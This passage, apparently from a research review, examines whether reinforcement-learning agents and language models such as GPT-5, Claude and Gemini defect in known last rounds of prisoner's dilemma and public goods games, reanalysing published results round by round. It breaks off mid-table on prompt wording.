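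The agent's first move therefore depends on the mix of games in training, as it did for the simulated agents that could confuse one-shot and repeated meetings. If the agent can defect first against tit-for-tat and cooperate afterwards, cooperating first brings more reward unless one-shot games make up more than a third of the training games. For an agent trained only in repeated games, that share is zero.

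An agent that sees the number of rounds remaining but has trained only in ten-round games is harder to predict. In training, it saw "no rounds remain" only after nine rounds of play, and an empty history only with nine rounds still to come. In a one-shot game, it sees both at once for the first time. It will probably defect if its network relies mainly on the number, and cooperate if it relies mainly on the history. Relying on either one earns the same reward in ten-round training. Experimenters could remove this ambiguity by varying the length of the training games, including some one-round games, and always showing the number of rounds left.

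### Language models that read the round number

A language model can read in its prompt how many rounds remain, so it doesn't need to learn to count them through reward. In one of Madmoun and Lahlou's prompts, for a prisoner's dilemma with several players, the model reads the current round number, the total and the number left, along with a request to consider the remaining rounds. A model can respond to this information without having trained on the game, by drawing on what it learned from text. But the same prompt describes trust and reputation as crucial for sustained cooperation, which may encourage the model to cooperate even when no rounds are left.

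Whether agents agree before a limit also depends on how the limit is expressed. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of language models negotiate a job offer. With a limit of five to nine turns, pairs using GPT-5.1-chat-latest, an older OpenAI model, agreed 98 to 100% of the time. With a limit of four to six minutes, they agreed in only 4% of negotiations if they were told the limit once at the start, and in 32% if every message showed the seconds remaining.

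Turns were easier to track than time because the model could count them in the conversation but had no clock. Sehgal and colleagues caution that the two conditions differed in other ways too, and a failure to reach agreement is not the same as defection. In a later test, they told the models to estimate before each move how much time had passed. This raised the agreement rate of GPT-5.1-chat-latest from 2% to 36% but slightly lowered that of the smaller GPT-5-mini. At least one model could therefore adapt to the deadline without a clock, but it rarely did unless instructed. A language model that keeps cooperating up to a deadline set only by the clock may not have noticed that the end was near.

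## What have trained agents done in last rounds and single meetings?

Researchers have rarely reported what an agent trained by reward does in a round it can recognise as the last. Most of the experiments below don't answer this, either because the agents learned to defect from the start or because the researchers reported totals for whole games instead of choices in each round. The clearest last-round effect comes from simulated evolution, in which strategies that defected only in the final round were the first to spread. None of these experiments put a trained agent in a game it could recognise as one-shot.

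### Learning against tit-for-tat

*Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) studied agents that used Q-learning. A Q-learner estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Some learners played against tit-for-tat and others against another Q-learner. They differed in how many past rounds they could take into account, whether they stored their estimates in a table or a recurrent network, and how long they kept trying out actions.

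Every learner found the best way to play against tit-for-tat. Playing against another learner was harder because the partner's behaviour kept changing as it learned. The agents that did best had longer histories, stored their estimates in tables and explored for longer.

Baker cites this work for the claim that an agent trained against tit-for-tat cooperates until the last step of a fixed-length game and indefinitely in an endless one. The claim agrees with theory, but the experiment gives little support for the part about the last step. The cited paper's abstract does not mention a last round. *Bounded Rationality in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a student survey by Tillett, describes the learners as estimating discounted future payoffs and does not mention a fixed end.

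In a discounted game, the best play against tit-for-tat depends on the discount factor. With the standard payoffs, an agent should defect in every round if the discount factor is below 1/4, alternate between defection and cooperation if it is between 1/4 and 2/3, and cooperate in every round if it is above 2/3. Optimal play against tit-for-tat therefore shows that the agents had learned to respond to a reciprocating partner, but not what they would do in a round they knew was the last.

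### Why a selfish leader might act fairly

When players move in turn, the end of a game can also remove the reason to be fair. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied Q-learners in games where one agent, the leader, moves first and the others respond. In one example, two players want to go out together, but one prefers a film and the other a ballet. The leader picks its favourite and earns 2 points, and the other player does best by going along, which earns it 1.

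Earlier work showed that selfish agents lead fairly if they take turns leading in a game without a fixed end, because each can expect the others to reciprocate. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi point out that this reasoning fails in games that end. A leader may defect at the last step, and the defection can spread back through all the earlier steps.

They therefore added a mediator, a separate learning program that chooses the leader at each step so as to make the total reward of the worst-off agent as high as possible. It keeps track of what each agent has earned, so it can let an agent that has acted fairly lead again. This gives a selfish agent a reason to act fairly as long as more steps remain.

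With the mediator, selfish agents learned to act fairly, and their total rewards became more equal. But the chance to lead again is a future reward, and a leader at the last step has no such chance. The more equal totals alone don't show how leaders behave at that step.

### Does cooperation unravel when strategies evolve?

Selection can change a population's behaviour without any individual agent learning. In *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Lindgren and Verendel (2013) simulated a very large population in which every strategy meets every other. Strategies that score above average become more common, and mutation keeps introducing every strategy at a small, steady rate.

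Their simpler model contains only conditional cooperators, which use threshold strategies like those Embrey and colleagues found in people. In a population that started out cooperating in all ten rounds, cooperation unravelled in the order that backward induction predicts. Strategies that defected only in round ten spread first, and strategies with earlier and earlier thresholds then replaced them until defection from round one dominated.

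Cooperation later returned and the cycle began again when the mutation rate was fairly high, but not when it was low. Lindgren and Verendel prove that in this model, a population dominated by constant defection is stable whenever mutation is rare enough.

They then added two kinds of strategy. "Convincers" cooperate in the first two rounds even if their partner defects in the first. "Followers" defect in the first round but switch to cooperation in the second if their partner cooperated in the first. After that, both behave like conditional cooperators. In every Nash equilibrium, both players still defect in every round, but cooperation could now keep returning even when mutation was very rare.

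Followers make this possible. While everyone else defects, followers open with defection and see only defection in return, so they earn exactly as much as a constant defector and can slowly become more common by chance. Once there are enough of them, convincers begin to do well.

With the standard payoffs and ten rounds, a convincer that is willing to cooperate to the end does better than a constant defector if more than 2 in 19 of its partners, or about 11%, are equally willing followers and the rest always defect. It earns 27 points against such a follower, with 0 in the first round and 3 in each of the other nine. Against a constant defector it earns 8, with 0 in each of the first two rounds and 1 in each of the other eight. Constant defection earns 10 against either.

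Cooperation returned most readily when the payoffs for defecting against a cooperator and for mutual defection were both low, and it returned over a wider range of payoffs in longer games. In part of this range, the population either settled into constant defection or kept cycling, depending on where it started. As mutation became rarer, the cooperative part of each cycle took up a smaller share of the total time.

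Cooperation can therefore return even after it has completely unravelled. But its return doesn't protect the last round, because each new outbreak of cooperation also unravels. The same population would seem fully cooperative, cooperative except near the end of the game, or wholly uncooperative, depending on when an observer looked. This is also a reason to examine a trained agent at several points in its training.

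### Training with an unpredictable end

Baker's training games had payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −2 and a 90% chance of another round, well above the 50% needed for grim trigger to sustain cooperation. Agents trained only on their own reward still settled on mutual defection, so they had no cooperation to withdraw at the end.

Baker changed the rewards during training to produce cooperation. In some games, each agent received a randomly weighted mix of its own reward and its partner's. Each agent saw only a noisy signal of the weights and knew how noisy its own signal was. An agent unsure whether its partner shared its interests had reason to watch its partner's actions and respond in kind.

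The agents were then tested with no shared rewards and no uncertainty. They cooperated with copies of themselves, and they defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Selfish training never produced this reciprocity. The reciprocity appeared sooner when the signals could be noisier, and it did not appear when both agents received the same noisy signal.

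These tests lasted exactly ten rounds, but nothing marked round ten as the last, so an agent that cooperated in that round was responding correctly to what it had learned. Baker also reports how many defections occurred per game but not in which rounds, so a defection in round ten counts the same as one in round three.

Even with a visible countdown, these agents' cooperation in the last round would be hard to interpret. Suppose an agent receives a share w of its own reward and 1 − w of its partner's. If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 2 by cooperating and 4w − 2(1 − w) = 6w − 2 by defecting. If the partner defects, the agent gets 4 − 6w by cooperating and 0 by defecting. In both cases, cooperation is better when w is below 2/3, even if no round follows.

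Baker's rules for choosing the shares imply that w was below 2/3 in about three of every eight training games. In those games the agents had a reason to cooperate that did not depend on future rounds. In the test they could see that rewards were no longer shared, but some of the habit of cooperating might have remained. Agents that cooperated in a known last round could therefore have either failed to recognise the end or learned to value their partner's reward.

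### A first meeting at the last step

Baker's three-agent experiment comes closer to a single meeting. In training, a random pair of the three agents played at each step. In the test, one agent watched the other two and played only at the last step, with a program that either always cooperated or always defected.

The trained agents defected much more often against the constant defector than against the constant cooperator. They had no history with either, so they must have been responding to how the program had treated the other player. Neither selfishly trained agents nor agents trained with shared rewards but no uncertainty ever learned to do this.

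The agent had no way to know that it would meet this partner only once. Games in this experiment lasted twenty steps on average during training. If they stopped at random as in the two-player version, an agent at any step could expect 19 more. Each pair plays in one step out of three, so the agent could expect to meet its new partner about six more times. It therefore made sense to start by cooperating with a partner that had cooperated with others.

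The test therefore shows that trained agents can use a partner's reputation when they have not met that partner before. To find out whether agents cooperate when they know they won't meet the partner again, the experimenters would have to tell them that the meeting is the only one, and include such meetings in training so that the agents learn what the message means.

### Language models trained by reward

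Piche and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train several open language models in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, with each model playing against itself. All of the models cooperated to some extent at first, but their average rewards drifted down towards the level of mutual defection. In a later comparison, every run with ordinary training ended at exactly 1.0 point per round, which is what two constant defectors earn.

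Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, obtained the same result with a smaller model and longer games. They trained pairs of Gemma-2-2b models in games of twenty rounds, and each model's prompt described the game and gave the outcome of the previous round. Both models learned to defect and averaged 1 point per round. Like Baker's selfish agents, they were already defecting before the last round, so their defection in round twenty doesn't show how a known end affects behavior.

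Garcia Segura and colleagues also trained a "shaper", a model that learns to influence how its partner learns, and it steered partners into being exploited. The shaper's prompt included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred over five consecutive games. Since these counts add up to the number of rounds played, the shaper could in principle have worked out when the last round was coming, while its partner could not. The trained pairs performed similarly overall when tested in games of other lengths, which suggests that the result did not depend on anticipating the last round.

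### How Advantage Alignment changes the incentive

Piche and colleagues obtained cooperation with a different method, Advantage Alignment. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if it has a positive advantage, meaning that the agent's reward from that point on is higher than average. Advantage Alignment adds a second quantity based on the partner's advantage. The total credit for the agent's action in round t is

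A₁(t) + βγ × S(t) × A₂(t),

where A₁ and A₂ are the agent's and the partner's advantages, β sets the strength of the addition and γ is the discount factor. S(t) is the sum of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most.

If the agent has been doing well, S is positive and training reinforces actions that also help the partner. If it has been doing badly, S is negative and training reinforces actions that hurt the partner. The result resembles tit-for-tat. The trained model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, cooperated with copies of itself and with constant cooperators, and it defected against constant defectors after losing the first round to them.

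S depends on earlier rounds, so the added quantity does not disappear in round ten. If the partner cooperates in that round, an agent that defects gains 2 points and its partner loses 3. Under the formula, training then favours cooperation only if βγS is above 2/3. Otherwise the agent's own gain is larger and training favours defection, since the calculation counts no reward after round ten. The method can therefore favour either choice in the last round, depending on how the earlier rounds went.

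The printed prompt for another game in the study, a negotiation over hats, books and balls, mentions multiple rounds without giving the number. If the prisoner's dilemma prompt was similar, the model would have had to learn from experience that games ended after ten rounds. It could have, because every training game had the same length.

### How much last-round defection can an average hide?

With Advantage Alignment, the models averaged 2.96 points per round against themselves. This is close to the 3 points for full cooperation, but defecting in one round out of ten would barely change the average.

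| What happens in a ten-round game | Average points per player per round |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate throughout | 3.00 |
| One player defects in round ten | 2.95 |
| Both defect in round ten | 2.80 |
| Both defect from round nine | 2.60 |
| Both defect throughout | 1.00 |

An average of 2.96 rules out mutual defection in the last round of every game, but it is compatible with one player defecting in that round in most games. If each player defects in round ten with probability d and cooperates in all other rounds, each loses d + d² points per game. An average of 2.96 corresponds to a loss of 0.4 points per game, so d could be as high as 31%.

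The variation between training runs suggests that the real rate was lower. Piche and colleagues report a result of 2.96 ± 0.10 and say this comparison used three runs. But two copies of a model can't average more than 3 points each, so three runs can't have a mean of 2.96 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The figures do fit the eight runs in the main experiment, one of which was unstable in this game. Seven runs at 3.0 and one at 2.7 would give this mean and standard deviation.

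If that happened, the seven stable agents cooperated in round ten nearly every time. This is an inference from rounded figures. A table of cooperation by round would settle it, but would not show why the agents cooperated. They may never have learned to identify round ten, they may have tried defection there too rarely to learn that it benefited them, or the added quantity may have outweighed the gain from defecting.

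Piche and colleagues also mention in a footnote that they observed no difference between training on games of fixed length and games of random length. These games were meant to represent endless play with discounting, and they used fixed lengths to save computation. If agents had learned to defect at a fixed end, the two kinds of training should have produced different behaviour in the last round. But even mutual defection there would lower the average by only 0.2 points, less than the gap between the stable and unstable runs suggested above, so the footnote is weak evidence that the agents ignored the end.

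The models' opening move is the behaviour most relevant to a single meeting. They opened by cooperating, even against opponents that always defected. If their prompt did not give the length of the game, they would probably cooperate in a one-shot game too, but only because they could not tell it from a repeated one.

### Lessons about the end that spread to other games

Madmoun and Lahlou's results show how experience of short games can change behaviour in a longer one. Four language models played a three-round prisoner's dilemma for two players, then a three-round version for four players, then a public goods game. The final task was a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish each other. Madmoun and Lahlou changed only the models' prompts, so their results do not show what training by reward does.

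After the first stage of one trial, the model that wrote the lessons correctly noted that players had cooperated early and defected in the final round. It recommended either cooperating unconditionally or defecting from round one. In the second stage, cooperation collapsed in round three, and the model then wrote that defecting from the start was the best strategy. This is roughly the conclusion that backward induction reaches from defection in the last round.

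Some players then applied this advice to the ten-round game, where punishment gave cooperation a better chance. One model cited the lesson from the four-player dilemma when it decided to defect in round one. Madmoun and Lahlou call this learned pessimism and found it in 62% of the written reasoning they examined. When they replaced the lessons with neutral advice, such as "consider the options carefully", learned pessimism appeared in less than 5%.

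The effect on earnings is harder to interpret.

| Before the ten-round game | Average tokens per player |
|---|---|
| No earlier games | 211.7 |
| All three earlier games, with strategic lessons | 153.6 |
| All three earlier games, with neutral advice | 251.1 |

Players with strategic lessons earned 27% less than players with no earlier games, and their contributions fell faster. But lower contributions can't explain the whole loss. Each player received 20 tokens a round and could keep them all, so players in a group that contributed nothing and never punished would have earned 200 tokens each. The players with strategic lessons averaged 153.6 tokens, so they lost at least 46 each to punishment, on average. The lessons may have made them more willing to punish as well as less willing to contribute.

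The group with neutral advice should have played like the group with no earlier games, because its players' weights had not changed and their advice contained nothing about the earlier games. Instead, they earned 39 tokens more. Either the neutral wording affected their play or the results vary considerably for other reasons, and the same could be true of part of the difference between the other two groups.

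Madmoun and Lahlou report that cooperation commonly collapsed in the final round in every group, even without the lessons. A model in the group with no earlier games explained that it would contribute nothing in round ten because no one could cooperate with it or punish it afterwards. The lessons led models to defect in earlier rounds too, when upcoming rounds still gave them a reason to cooperate.

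## Do language models defect when told a round is the last?

Some language models defect in a round they can recognise as the last, while others keep cooperating. In experiments published between January and June 2026, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro switched to defection in the final round, while Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and the largest Qwen 2.5 model tested showed little or no change. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of its final rounds, but that figure combines several games and many kinds of partner.

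These are general-purpose models, and none were trained on the games in the experiments. They were released between 2024 and early 2026, and newer models have since surpassed them.

### Exactly ten rounds or at least ten

Pal and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, using ten-round games in which they changed only the statement about length. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B each played one game against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of fifteen games in each version. The payoffs were the standard 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the moves had the neutral labels L and R. Before each choice, the model read the rules, the length of the game, all earlier moves and the current round number, and it had to answer with a single letter.

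When the models were told only that the game would last at least ten rounds, all five cooperated in every round. When they were told it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in every game. The other four still cooperated throughout.

GPT-5 therefore beat each of the others by 32 points to 27, and finished with 28 against itself. It could have earned 30 against itself by defecting in round nine, but its partner was identified only as "another agent". A player does better to wait until round ten if it thinks its partner is less than 50% likely to be planning a last-round defection. GPT-5's play is consistent with that belief, or with reasoning only one step back from the end of the game.

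Pal and colleagues find the other models' cooperation in round ten remarkable, but the models may not have noticed that it was the last round. The researchers told them the game's length and the round number but never said that round ten was the last, so a model had to compare the two numbers to work that out.

The fifteen games also provide less evidence than fifteen independent trials would. Every model cooperated for the first nine rounds, so the prompt for round ten was identical in every game. Each model answered it six times (twice in the game against itself), but Pal and colleagues had chosen settings that made the answers nearly repeatable, so the six answers are close to a single observation of each model.

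Even so, only GPT-5 changed its choice because the game was ending. Pal and colleagues separately asked each model fifty times what it would do after a round of mutual cooperation in a game of "several rounds", and all five cooperated every time. In round ten, every model except GPT-5 made the same choice.

### Round-by-round choices on a larger scale

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, ten of which Affonso classes as cooperation games. The prompts gave the current round and the total number of rounds, and the models could write their reasoning before choosing. The table shows how often nine of the models cooperated.

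| Model | Trials | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100% | 74.6% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100% | 75.6% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100% | 73.6% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 89.7% | 57.4% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 86.9% | 65.6% | 54.1% | 0% |
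| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 62.5% | 41.1% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 616 | 12.8% | 7.0% | 5.5% | 1.0% |

Affonso sorts the models into three types. The first, of which Gemini 3 Pro is the main example, cooperates until round nine and then defects. The second, which includes GPT-5 Nano, defects from the start. The third, which includes the two Opus models, keeps cooperating in most final rounds. Affonso suggests that models of this third type may value cooperation for its own sake, but adds that they may simply not be inclined to apply backward induction.

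A model's developer predicts its type less reliably than Affonso's summary implies. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cooperated in 32 of 68 trials in round nine and only one in round ten, almost the same pattern as Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 53 of 87 trials in round nine and 28 in round ten, so one of Anthropic's four larger models showed a clear endgame effect.

### What the 57% contains

Four of the ten cooperation games are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. One has the standard payoffs, two have a temptation payoff of 6 or 7 points instead of 5, and the fourth has a temptation payoff of 4 and gives 2 points for mutual defection. Three others are public goods games, and the last three concern a shared resource, a restaurant bill split equally, and a bar worth visiting only if fewer than 60% of people go.

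Affonso compares the final-round rates with a prediction of zero cooperation, but that prediction does not hold for all of these games. In the shared-resource game, for example, each player takes up to 50 units, and everyone gets nothing if the total is above 70. A selfish player who expects the others to take 35 should take no more than 35, even in the last round. Affonso also describes the bar game as lasting twenty rounds, so its tenth round would not be the last. The round-by-round analysis still seems to include the bar game, because its 7,668 trials equal the sum of the trial counts for all ten games.

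The partners matter even more. Opus 4.6 and the other larger models played only against fixed programs, with one trial for each combination of game and program. Affonso lists thirteen programs for the prisoner's dilemma, and several of them defect whatever the model does or defect without provocation. Suppose a model played grim trigger and had no endgame effect at all. By round ten it would still be cooperating with only eight of the thirteen:

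- the program that always cooperates
- tit-for-tat and two close variants of it
- grim trigger
- a program that cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round
- a program that punishes defections with longer and longer runs of defection
- a program that cooperates if its partner has done so more than half the time

Eight out of thirteen is 62%. A model playing tit-for-tat would cooperate with 65 to 73% of the programs in round ten, depending on how one of them opens. Affonso found rates of 56 to 59% for three of the Claude models. These are not far below the rate for a player that never defects first, so they do not mean that the models betrayed four cooperative partners in ten.

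Other figures from the same experiment support this reading. Over all rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. If those rates held in round ten and 59% of its partners had cooperated in round nine, the model would have cooperated 57% of the time without any endgame effect. Partners' average cooperation rate in the round before each of the model's choices was higher, at 72%, so there may have been some last-round defection too. Affonso does not break down the round-ten choices by game or by the partner's previous move, but the public raw data would allow it.

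The sample is also small. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 41 of 72 final rounds, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 45 to 68%. The apparent rise from round nine to round ten is a difference of one trial.

Pooling results across games and partners is much less of a problem for Gemini 3 Pro, because it defected in the tenth round of all 61 trials. Before that, it had cooperated fairly reliably. Affonso reports that it cooperated 77.5% of the time after its partner had cooperated, but this figure includes round ten. If about two-thirds of its partners cooperated in round nine, as they did on average over the game, the rate before the final round was about 87%.

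The Gemini 3 models' written reasoning also changed in round ten, when words about defecting replaced words such as "trust" and "reputation", which had been common until then. Affonso connects this with the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues. That model isn't needed to explain the choices, because cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting is the best reply to tit-for-tat and to grim trigger, both of which were among the partners.

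### Paying into a shared pot

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested models that seem to respond to the kind of horizon a game has but not to reaching its end. The models, from Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 family, have between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. They played a public goods game in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and each token put into the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens.

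One version of the game lasted ten rounds, and another continued after each round with probability 0.8. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more in the open-ended version, depending on the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The smaller models and the versions of the models not trained to follow instructions contributed about the same in both games.

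Game theory predicts a difference in this direction. If all four players contribute everything, each earns 32 tokens a round, and a player who keeps everything while the others contribute earns 44. If nobody contributes, each earns 20. Grim trigger can sustain full contribution when the continuation probability is at least (44 − 32)/(44 − 20) = 0.5, and a probability of 0.8 is well above that. With a fixed end, backward induction predicts no contributions.

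But the open-ended game was also shorter, lasting five rounds on average instead of ten. A player that considered how much of the game remained, without reasoning back from the end, would have had less reason to contribute at the start. Teo concludes that the model recalls a typical response for each type of game instead of reasoning about its position in the particular game.

Teo also told the models that the current round was the final one, which is the most explicit statement of a last round in any of these experiments. The largest model still contributed its usual amount at four of the five temperatures, and Teo treats the exception as noise.

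The prompt's wording may have weakened the test, however. Teo's printed example describes a game of ten rounds, lists the results of two, and then labels the next round as the final one. If the models were given that version, they had contradictory information about the game's length. In the ordinary ten-round games, the prompt did not include the current round number, so a model could find it only by counting the earlier results.

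Those ordinary games still support the same conclusion. In the last round, the 32-billion-parameter model contributed an average of 8.0 of its 20 tokens, which reduced its own payoff by 4.8 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model contributed 15.6, which reduced its payoff by 9.3. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round, while contributions in the human experiment that Teo used for comparison fell by 0.91 tokens a round.

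Two other experiments with shared pots did find defection toward the end. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, and listed "end-game alignment toward defection" among the patterns they found across models and languages. Madmoun and Lahlou saw cooperation collapse in the final round of their public goods games.

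In Huynh and colleagues' game, three players each decide whether to contribute 10 tokens or keep them. The experimenters multiply the contributions by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and divide the result equally. The players, who played in English or Vietnamese, knew there would be ten rounds. In the last round, a player who contributes loses 6.33 tokens with the lowest multiplier, 3.33 with the middle one and 0.33 with the highest. Because a player gains almost nothing by keeping the tokens with the highest multiplier, a drop in contributions there would have to come from something other than a careful weighing of the payoffs.

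GPT-4o was in both this study and the one by Pal and colleagues, where it cooperated to the end. The difference may be partly due to playing in a group. In a two-player game, a player can respond to a defection by defecting against the partner responsible. In a shared-pot game without a separate punishment stage, a player can only stop contributing, which also hurts those who cooperated. Cooperation in a group can therefore break down before the last round even if no player is thinking about the end.

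### Fixed lengths and random endings

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared games of a fixed length with games of the same expected length that ended at random. It adapted an experiment that Dal Bó had run with people. The models played games of exactly one, two or four rounds, or games in which the chance of another round was 0, 50 or 75%. Each player earned 65 points for mutual cooperation and 35 for mutual defection. A lone defector earned 100 and the partner 10. The prompt described the models as undergraduates taking part in a research project. The table gives the percentage of all choices that were cooperative.

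| | Exactly 1 round | 0% chance of another | Exactly 2 rounds | 50% chance | Exactly 4 rounds | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.9 | 31.2 | 37.5 | 48.4 | 46.9 | 36.6 |
| o1 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5 | 100 | 25.0 | 100 | 30.5 | 98.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.0 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 65.2 | 40.6 | 65.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 21.1 | 13.5 |
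| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| People | 10.3 | 9.2 | 10.1 | 27.4 | 21.4 | 37.6 |

Taken together, the models cooperated more when the ending was random, as people did, but nearly all of the difference came from the two Claude models. The other four averaged 16% cooperation in two-round games and 20% in games with a random ending and the same expected length. In four-round games the order reversed, with 18% cooperation compared with 14% in the corresponding random-ending games.

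For the Claude models, the difference in cooperation between one-round and repeated games may have little to do with the prospect of future rounds. A game with a 0% chance of another round is the same as a game of exactly one round, and people treated the two alike. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in 37.5% of its choices when told that the game had one round, and in all of them when told that the chance of another round was 0%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that mentioning possible future rounds was enough to prompt cooperation, even when no more rounds could follow.

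People also cooperated more when the chance of another round rose from 50% to 75%. That increase crossed the 54% minimum needed for grim trigger to sustain cooperation with these payoffs. The models' average cooperation rate barely changed, from 38.4% at the lower chance to 37.8% at the higher one.

These averages cover whole games, so we can infer little about the last round from them unless they are very low. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated in about two of its 128 choices in four-round games, and o1 in about four. Since a quarter of those choices came in the last round, R1 could have cooperated in at most 6% of last rounds and o1 in at most 13%. But both had been defecting from the beginning, so neither shows an endgame effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 37.5% of its choices in two-round games, which could mean that it cooperated in three-quarters of first rounds and no last rounds, or at the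 same rate in both.

### The results side by side

| Study | Models | What they knew about the length | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, June 2025 | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | One, two or four rounds | Whole-game averages only; at most 13% cooperation for o1 and 6% for R1 in four-round games |
| Huynh and colleagues, December 2025 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large | Ten rounds | Shift towards defection |
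| Pal and colleagues, January 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B | "The interaction lasts 10 rounds", with the round number | Cooperation in every game |
| Pal and colleagues, January 2026 | GPT-5 | The same | Defection in every game |
| Affonso, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Current round and total | 56–59% cooperation |
| Affonso, April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The same | 32% cooperation, down from 61% |
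| Affonso, April 2026 | GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro | The same | 0–1.5% cooperation, down from 30–54% |
| Affonso, April 2026 | GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.0 Flash | The same | 0.5–1% cooperation, after little in any round |
| Teo, June 2026 | Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | Ten rounds, then "This is the final round" | No drop at four of five temperatures |

GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro behave most like experienced human players, who mostly cooperate in the first round but, in most experiments, cooperate in only 0 to 7% of known final rounds. People usually needed many games to learn this pattern, but the models showed it without any practice in the experiment.

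### Why the same model can give different answers

Three of the models behaved very differently from one study to another, so the experimental set-up must account for part of the disagreement. GPT-4o cooperated in every round in Pal and colleagues' study but less than half the time in Zheng and colleagues' four-round games. DeepSeek-R1 almost never cooperated in those four-round games, but Affonso found that it cooperated 37% of the time across the ten cooperation games.

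The results differ most for Llama 3.3 70B, which cooperated in every round of the ten-round games that Pal and colleagues ran, but in only 20% of Affonso's cooperation games on average. In Affonso's experiment, it cooperated less often after its partner cooperated (14%) than after its partner defected (22%). Affonso asks whether this response reflects something the model learned or is a by-product of its training.

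A third possibility is that the model lost track of the history. Pal and colleagues used L for cooperation throughout. Affonso drew a new pair of letters for each trial, and writes that the letter for cooperation could switch from one round to the next. If the letters did change meaning within a game, a model would find it hard to tell from the record what its partner had done. The larger models seem to have coped, since they responded sharply to their partners' moves.

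### Newer models and reasoning before the answer

Newer models from OpenAI and Google look more likely to defect in the last round. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in round ten, the last, while GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro defected. But three of these five results come from one experiment and two from another, so the difference between generations partly reflects differences between the experiments. Anthropic's models show no steady trend. Sonnet 4 cooperated in every last round in Pal and colleagues' experiment, while in Affonso's, Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 32% of last rounds and Sonnet 4.6 in 59%.

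Size doesn't explain the pattern either. Teo suggests that backward induction may appear only in models with more than 32 billion parameters, citing the last-round defection in Affonso's experiment. Some of the larger models in that experiment defected, but the Opus models mostly did not, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, cooperated to the end in Pal and colleagues' study.

Reasoning before answering might help a model notice that no rounds remain. Pal and colleagues set GPT-5's reasoning effort to high, so it could work through the problem before giving its one-letter answer. They list no such setting for the other four models, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 defected because it was a newer model or because it had more opportunity to think.

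Affonso tested two models with and without extended reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.3% of its choices with reasoning and 39.8% without it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 26.5% and 28.5%. This suggests that reasoning does not make these models much less cooperative overall, but averages over whole games could easily hide a last-round effect. If reasoning had removed all cooperation from the last of ten rounds and changed nothing else, a model that would otherwise cooperate 30% of the time in that round would lose only three percentage points on its average.

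Reasoning models also differ in how often they cooperate. In Zheng and colleagues' games, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned at length and almost never cooperated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking cooperated in around 40% of its choices in the two- and four-round games.

### Sensitivity to the wording

The prediction that a player will defect in the last round applies only if the player is trying to earn as many points as it can, and a model that cooperates may not be. Pal and colleagues told the models in their ten-round games that the final reward was the total number of points, but did not tell them to maximise it.

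Pal and colleagues tested the effect of adding the instruction "Maximize your own number of points" in games of "several rounds". They asked each model fifty times what it would do after mutual cooperation.

| Model | Cooperates without the sentence | Cooperates with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
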